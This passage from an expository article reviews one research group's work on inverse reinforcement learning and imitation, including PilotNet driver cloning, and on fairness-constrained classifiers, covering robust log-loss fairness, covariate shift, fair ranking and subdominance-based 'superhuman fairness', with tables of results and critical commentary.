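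Monfort tested this on 120 depth-camera videos of household tasks such as making cereal and taking medicine. The program processed all 63 test movements in 1.052 seconds. The table shows its accuracy in naming the current activity, both when it was given the start and end of each activity and when it had to infer them.

| Method and share of movement observed | Boundaries known | Boundaries unknown |
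|---|---|---|
| Inverse linear-quadratic, 20% | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| Inverse linear-quadratic, 40% | 82.5% | 69.8% |
| Inverse linear-quadratic, 60% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| Inverse linear-quadratic, 80% | 90.4% | 77.8% |
| Inverse linear-quadratic, 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier conditional random field, 100% | 86.0% | 68.2% |

The early predictions are more impressive than the perfect final score, since the hand's position at its target largely reveals the activity. The comparison with the earlier method is also inexact because that method was scored on the original data, which Monfort changed. He merged "moving" with whatever activity followed it, dropped movements without a goal and split "opening" into two activities. He points out that merging made the first half of each movement more ambiguous, so the changes did not all favour his method.

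Linear-quadratic models handle obstacles poorly. An arm can pass a box on the left or the right, but a single bell curve centres on the path between the two, which may go through the box. Monfort added waypoints from a coarse planner that accounted for obstacles, along with a learned penalty for straying from them. In tests on held-out scenes with a seven-joint robot arm, the combined method reached a target from the required side without a collision 90% of the time for the right side and 88% for the left. When the arm had to carry a can of liquid without spilling it, the method succeeded in only 66% of scenes, compared with 45% without the linear-quadratic step. Monfort attributes most of the remaining failures to the coarse planner, which represented small tilts of the can poorly.

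### Imitating someone with a different body

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning requires the imitator to reproduce the demonstrator's feature totals, which may be impossible if their bodies differ. A wheeled robot, for example, can't match the number of stairs a person climbs. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) later proved, in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, a limit on how much worse such a learner can do when its actions have different effects from the demonstrator's. The limit depends on how different the effects are.

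Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, took a different approach based on the group's prediction game. The opponent chooses a policy, or rule for acting, that the demonstrator might have been following, while the imitator chooses its own policy to keep the worst-case difference small:

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi}\ \text{loss}(\hat\pi,\check\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\check\pi}[\text{feature totals}]=\text{demonstrated average}$$

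The imitator's policy is $\hat\pi$ and the opponent's is $\check\pi$. Moment matching applies only to the opponent, so the imitator can move in its own way. For example, if the loss is the distance at each point in time between a robot and the person it imitates, and the person takes the stairs, the robot can take a ramp that stays close to them.

The designer also chooses the loss that measures how good the imitation is, provided it is a sum over time steps. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2021), Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang prove that the older method of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case of this kind of game that uses log loss.

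The 2016 game is hard to solve because the number of policies grows exponentially. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 time steps, each player has 2⁵⁰ fixed policies, or about a million billion. Chen and colleagues used the double oracle method, which starts with a few policies for each player, solves the game using only those policies, adds each player's best reply to that solution, and repeats. The method works well if the solution needs only a few policies, but this isn't guaranteed.

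Bashiri and colleagues avoided this exponential growth by tracking how often each player takes each action in each state, instead of listing whole policies. The small example then needs 100 numbers per player. They report benefits on artificial data and in a highway driving simulation. But as written, their faster version gives both players the same environment and possible moves, so it doesn't cover transfer between different bodies.

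### Copying drivers at Nvidia

Monfort also worked on PilotNet, a prominent example of behavioural cloning in which a neural network learned to steer from camera images by copying human drivers. He did this as an intern at the chip company Nvidia from November 2015 to May 2016, while still a doctoral student. According to his résumé, he designed and built PilotNet's network architecture, training algorithms and data tools. The team wanted to avoid hand-picked features such as lane markings and guard rails, and rules based on them. They tested the system in simulation and then on a real car.

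PilotNet showed that copying human drivers could control a real vehicle without anyone writing down what drivers care about. It did not test the thesis's claim about generalisation, because it did not compare the copied policy with one planned from inferred costs. Steering along a road also suits behavioural cloning, since ordinary driving supplies many examples. Bashiri and colleagues say that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, and that its errors compound through covariate shift. A car that drifts slightly gets camera views that were rare in training, so it steers worse and drifts further.

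Later evidence suggests that inferring a goal does not guarantee generalisation either. *BC-IRL* (2023) introduced a different way to learn rewards and compared it with variants of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method's rewards transferred better to new task settings, and in difficult cases it succeeded more than twice as often as the existing inverse reinforcement learning methods.

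### From imitation to video

Monfort joined MIT as a postdoctoral researcher in September 2016 and became a research scientist a year later. His main project there was Moments in Time, a collection of one million videos for training systems to recognise actions and events. He also worked on detecting activities across several cameras and on comparing computer vision with the human brain.

Monfort continued some of the imitation work for a while. His résumé lists two conference papers from 2017, one on learning to navigate from images and one with Ziebart on predicting the goal of a person controlling a robot remotely. That year he also helped organise a workshop on learning from demonstrations. He advised iSee.ai on autonomous driving from December 2017 to May 2019, and in 2019 he co-authored a paper on predicting the paths of several moving agents at once. His other listed publications from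 2018 to about 2021 are on video understanding and neural networks, and none are on inverse reinforcement learning.

### What the costs reveal about values

How well inverse reinforcement learning can infer what people want from watching them depends on how they make mistakes. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, note that inverse optimal control for a single person assumes approximately optimal behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, identify the same assumption as central to inverse reinforcement learning. The maximum-entropy version allows for mistakes but assumes they become exponentially less likely as they sacrifice more reward. So someone who avoids a bridge every day because they wrongly believe it is closed will look like someone who dislikes the bridge.

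The model also can't separate weak preferences from careless choices. A 73–27 split fits a person who slightly prefers the first route and chooses carefully just as well as one who strongly prefers it but often makes mistakes. More observations of the same choice would not settle which is right.

Missing features cause another problem. Monfort's soccer model records the last two actions and where the ball went, but not where the defenders were. If a player passes backwards because an opponent blocks the way, the model can account for the pass only through distances, angles and the type of action. It may still predict passes well, but its costs would poorly reflect what the player was trying to do. In his thesis, Monfort calls the reliance on hand-picked features a current limitation and suggests combining maximum-entropy methods with neural networks that learn from raw images.

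The adversarial version does not require the demonstrations to be optimal. A person must still choose the features, and if the demonstrators share a systematic mistake, the averages the opponent must match will include it.

An imitator can also perform well without learning the right values. If a person's true cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features, matching the average feature totals gives the imitator the same expected cost, whatever the true weights are. This is useful for copying a task, but it makes successful imitation weak evidence that the learned weights are correct. Wrong weights may do no harm until the program uses them to plan somewhere new, where inferred costs were supposed to work better than copied actions.

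## Making fair decisions when data or goals are uncertain

Ashkan Rezaei and Omid Memarrast worked on classifiers that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Designers of these classifiers want accurate decisions that don't treat groups unequally. Leaving gender or race out of the data doesn't prevent unequal treatment, because other details, such as a postcode, often reveal them. Researchers therefore usually examine the decisions themselves with a group fairness measure, a number that shows how differently a classifier treats two groups.

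### Three measures that conflict

Suppose 20 men and 35 women apply for jobs, and 10 of each group are qualified. Each row of the table shows hiring decisions that exactly satisfy one common fairness measure.

| Measure | What must be equal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants hired | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Equalised odds | Share of qualified applicants hired | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
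| | Share of unqualified applicants hired | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Predictive rate parity | Share of hired applicants who are qualified | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| | Share of rejected applicants who are qualified | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

With the decisions that satisfy equalised odds, 50% of the men but only 37% of the women are hired, a demographic parity gap of 13 percentage points. With the decisions that satisfy predictive rate parity, 14% of the women are hired, and 6 of the 10 qualified women are rejected, compared with only 2 of the 10 qualified men. Except in special cases, no set of decisions can satisfy all three measures. Equalised opportunity, a weaker version of equalised odds, applies only to the qualified applicants.

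### A fairness rule for the predictor

Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification*, added a fairness rule to the group's prediction game. The opponent must still reproduce the training averages, and the predictor must now also have a fairness gap of zero on the training data. For demographic parity, the game is

$$\min_{\hat P\ \text{fair}}\ \max_{\check P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat P(\check Y\mid X,A)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X,\check Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X,Y)\big]$$

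where $A$ is the person's group. Without the fairness rule, the solution is ordinary logistic regression. The rule changes it by putting a ceiling on the probabilities for one group and a floor under those for the other. If the two groups are the same size, for example, a ceiling of 0.8 for the favoured group comes with a floor of 0.2 for the other. A favoured applicant's probability of 0.95 falls to 0.8, a disfavoured applicant's 0.1 rises to 0.2, and a probability of 0.6 stays the same in either group.

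To find the two limits, the algorithm sorts the probabilities in each group and moves both limits until the group averages match. It then adjusts the feature weights and repeats. Because the problem is convex, the algorithm reaches the global optimum, whereas several other methods can get stuck in a local one.

The rule equalises average probabilities, so it holds exactly only if the decision-maker chooses at random with those probabilities. An employer who hires everyone with a probability above 0.5 would make the same decision at 0.95 as at 0.8. In this example, the rule would affect the employer's decisions only through the changed feature weights.

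Equalised odds needs an extra step because its limits depend on whether the applicant is qualified, which nobody knows when making the decision. Rezaei and colleagues estimate whether the applicant is qualified from the opponent's probabilities. They prove that, with unlimited data and fully expressive features, the method finds the fair predictor closest to the true probabilities in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

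In his doctoral thesis, *Distributionally-Robust and Specification-Robust Fairness for Machine Learning*, Memarrast (2023) describes how the work was divided. Rezaei formulated the classifier, derived its solution, wrote the optimisation algorithm and ran most of the experiments. Rizal Fathony, who shares first authorship of the paper, contributed to the convergence proof and to the discussion of how to find the limits. Memarrast prepared the data and ran the rival methods.

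The experiments used three data sets that are standard in fairness research. Adult has 45,222 census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. COMPAS covers 6,167 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who reoffends. The third covers 20,649 law students, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. The groups are based on gender in Adult and on race in the other two. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random splits, each using 70% of the data for training.

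A classifier that decides at random is perfectly fair by these measures, so methods should be judged by how much accuracy they lose for the fairness they gain. For demographic parity on Adult, Rezaei's classifier had both a lower average error and a smaller average gap than every other fair method. The result on the law data was much weaker, showing only that no other method was significantly better on both measures. For equalised odds, Rezaei's classifier had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on Adult and COMPAS. A post-processing method by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, which adjusts the decisions of a finished classifier, was about as fair or fairer but made significantly more errors. Rezaei's classifier took about 5 seconds on one split of Adult, compared with 80 and 100 seconds for two other methods.

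### When the applicants change

A classifier that is fair on its training data may be unfair on later applicants. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lender whose applicants change with the economy. They assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of applicants changes but applicants with the same characteristics, including group, remain as likely to repay a loan as before. The lender knows the new applicants' characteristics but not who will repay.

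For demographic parity, this is enough, since the lender can simply compare approval rates. Equalised opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, and the lender doesn't know who they are. Rezaei and colleagues let the opponent's labels stand in for the missing outcomes:

$$\min_{\hat P}\ \max_{\check P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}\big[-\log \hat P(\check Y\mid X,A)\big]+\mu\,\big(\text{approval gap among people }\check P\text{ labels as repayers}\big)$$

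The opponent must match the averages from the old, labelled applicants. It must also give each group a plausible share of repayers among the new applicants. The researchers estimate that share with Anqi Liu and Ziebart's earlier robust classifier, and their predictor uses the density ratio in the same way as that classifier. A search then sets the penalty weight $\mu$ to the value at which the estimated gap is zero.

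Rezaei was again the main author and ran most of the experiments, while Liu helped formulate the problem and generate the shifted samples. The tests used COMPAS and three smaller data sets, on German credit (1,000 people), drug use (1,885) and irregular heartbeat (452). The researchers created three strengths of shift in each data set by sampling training and test cases differently along the direction in which the data varied most. They drew ten samples at each strength and compared the method with six others, which variously corrected for the shift, unfairness, both or neither.

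The new method had the smallest equalised opportunity gap in 10 of the 12 settings. In four of those ten, its error was also no higher than the best rival's. The COMPAS results are weak evidence about the fairness penalty, because the best penalty weight was close to zero under the larger shifts. The artificial shift happened to make the decisions fairer, and methods that ignored either fairness or the shift did almost as well. On German credit, by contrast, the gap grew with the shift for most rivals but stayed near zero for the new method.

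The method also shares the weakness of Liu's. On the drug data, it had a large gap under the mildest shift, and Rezaei and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to the density ratios, which they estimated from only two summary dimensions of the data. They leave tests on naturally shifted data to future work and warn practitioners to check the covariate shift assumption, which would fail if, for example, a recession made similar applicants less likely to repay than before.

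### Fair rankings

Memarrast led the extension to rankings in *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (2021), with help from Rezaei and Fathony. People pay more attention to the top of a list, so the method compares how much exposure each group gets. It applies the prediction game to rankings and adds a penalty for unequal exposure, whose weight the designer chooses. In an example in Memarrast's thesis, first place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. A list of seven men and three women has six relevant men in the first six places and the one relevant woman in seventh. The men's average exposure is 0.37 and the women's is 0.12. Moving the women to second, fourth and eighth place brings both averages to about 0.29, while a standard score for the list's usefulness falls only from 1 to 0.95.

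### Beating existing decisions on every measure

All of these methods require someone to choose which measure matters and, in most cases, how much accuracy to give up for it. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, argue that asking the people involved for their preferences isn't enough, because someone must still decide whose preferences count for more. They instead train a classifier to beat a set of reference decisions, made by people or another system, on every measure at once. Anyone who wants fewer errors and smaller gaps should prefer a classifier that succeeds to the reference decisions, whatever weight they give to each measure.

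The idea came from imitation learning. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the average of the demonstrations, so poor demonstrations make the imitator worse. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022), Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues trained an imitator to beat each demonstration by a margin on every performance measure. A poor demonstration is easy to beat, so it has little effect on training. When moving a computer cursor to a target, the imitator beat 78% of the demonstrations on every measure. The maximum-entropy method beat 50%, or 72% after the researchers selectively cleaned the data.

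Subdominance is a surrogate loss for the number of references that a classifier fails to beat. It penalises the classifier for failing to beat a reference by a margin on each measure:

$$\text{subdominance}=\sum_k\Big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\text{classifier})-f_k(\text{reference})\big)+1\Big]_+$$

Here $f_k$ is the value of measure $k$ (lower is better), $\alpha_k$ is a slope, and 1 is the margin. The bracket with a plus sign counts as zero when its contents are negative. Suppose the slope is 10 for both measures. If the classifier's error is 0.20 and the reference's is 0.18, the penalty is 10 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.2. If the classifier's parity gap is 0.05 and the reference's is 0.15, the contents are 10 × (−0.10) + 1 = 0, so this measure adds no penalty and the total is 1.2.

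A tie carries a penalty of 1, and a narrow win still carries some penalty. With a slope of 10, the classifier needs a lead of 0.1 to avoid the penalty entirely. Losing on any measure carries a penalty above 1, so the average subdominance is at least the share of references the classifier fails to beat, and reducing the average also limits that share.

The algorithm learns the slopes along with the classifier. With a steeper slope, the classifier needs a smaller lead over the references, which suits measures on which the references are already good. On Adult without noise, the learned slope was 62.62 for error, equivalent to a lead of 1.6 percentage points, and 4.98 for predictive rate parity, equivalent to a lead of about 20 points. The classifier is a logistic regression model. At each training step, it draws random decisions for the people in each set of references, and the algorithm adjusts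 its weights to make draws with low subdominance more likely.

Memarrast and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new references from the same source. If the classifier beats 45 of 50 training references by more than the full margin on every measure, it should beat at least 90% of new ones on average. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that the achievable combinations of error and fairness form a convex set, which they concede may be unrealistic for neural networks.

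Memarrast formulated the method and ran the experiments, according to his thesis, and Linh Vu helped with the code, the data and some of the rival methods.

### How often it beat the references

Algorithms generated all the reference decisions in these tests, so the researchers did not test "superhuman" performance against real human decision-makers. The Adult references came from the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which aimed for demographic parity. The COMPAS references came from Rezaei's 2019 classifier, which aimed for equalised odds. For each data set, Memarrast and colleagues generated 50 sets of references from different random splits of half the data and kept the other half for the final test. In some tests, they imitated human error by randomly flipping 20% of the outcomes and group labels before the algorithms produced their decisions.

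The table shows the share of references that each method beat on all four measures, which were error and the gaps in demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive rate parity.

| Method | Adult, no noise | Adult, 20% noise | COMPAS, no noise | COMPAS, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Joint optimisation of all three gaps | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Post-processing for demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
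| Post-processing for equalised odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
| Rezaei's classifier for demographic parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rezaei's classifier for equalised odds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column is the best evidence for the method. On the Adult dataset without noise, the closest competing method beat only 42% of the references. That method, by Brian Hsu and colleagues, weighs all three gaps together. It was more accurate, with an error of 19.6% compared with 21.1%, but had larger gaps on all three fairness measures.

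The COMPAS references were much easier to beat. Without noise, both post-processing methods also beat all of them. Rezaei's equalised-odds classifier, the type that produced these references, was wrong on 45% of COMPAS test cases even when trained on more data.

The noisy tests are also hard to interpret. Noise makes the references worse, so a classifier can score higher without being better. Memarrast and colleagues also added noise to the rivals' training data, but they do not make clear whether their own method learned from noisy or clean outcomes. Even without noise, small differences in the table deserve little weight because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Another table gives 94% for demographic parity alone on Adult without noise, which is impossible if the classifier beat 96% of the references on all four measures.

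### Shared bias and missing measures

A classifier can beat every reference and still be unfair if the references share a bias. Suppose they all approve 60% of men and 30% of women. A classifier that approves 55% of men and 35% of women has a smaller gap than any of them, but the gap is still 20 percentage points. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the references are "well-intentioned, noisy reflections" of the trade-offs people want, and that it may not provide an adequate degree of fairness if that assumption fails.

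The method partly handles the case where only some of the people who made the reference decisions are prejudiced. It rewards smaller gaps between groups and never larger ones, so someone who wants a group to do badly cannot push the classifier in that direction. It does not protect against biased records, because error, equalised odds and predictive rate parity all depend on the recorded outcomes. If managers have underrated women's work for years, a classifier can look fair by these measures while repeating the managers' judgments.

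The list of measures matters just as much. If it covers gender but not age, a classifier can beat every reference on the list while treating older applicants worse than any reference did. Memarrast and colleagues say that the classifier will be "oblivious" to any idea of fairness not on the list, which should ideally cover everything the people involved care about. But each added measure is another on which the classifier can fall short of the references. Memarrast's thesis tests five measures on Adult, but the test is mild because two of them, the gaps in false negatives and false positives, are the components of a third, the equalised odds gap.

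The references can also make different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, so the problem of choosing one returns. If one reference has an error of 18% and a parity gap of 15 points, and another has an error of 25% and a gap of 1 point, there may be no classifier that beats both. Minimising subdominance then gives a compromise that depends on the slopes and the number of references of each kind. So the method replaces an explicit choice of weights with a choice of references and measures. This is useful when people cannot agree on weights but trust the existing decisions to be roughly right. When they can agree, Memarrast and colleagues expect a classifier trained for that trade-off to do better. They planned to test the method on fairness decisions made by people.

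### From superhuman to acceptable

The group has since applied subdominance to imitation learning again. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) combines it with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The 2022 method learned a cost function and then had to find the best behaviour under it, which is impractical for many realistic tasks. The new method uses subdominance itself as the training signal instead of learning a cost function. None of the eight students is an author, though Rushit Shah and Nikolaos Agadakos were Memarrast's lab mates.

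The paper also has the more modest aim of producing behaviour that the demonstrator finds acceptable. It draws on Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing hard decisions often settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best one. For example, someone learning to fly a simulated lunar lander may be happy with a slow, jerky landing as long as it doesn't crash. Shah and colleagues prove that if an imitator's subdominance to a demonstration is zero, its behaviour is acceptable to the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator's standards haven't been learned. The proof requires that those standards depend only on the listed costs and that a higher cost never makes behaviour more acceptable.

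They also compare short portions of the demonstrations, so a smooth final approach can still be useful for training when the rest of the flight was poor. They report much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing imitation methods, but describe the results only as competitive on the tasks' own scoring, which the imitator never sees in training.
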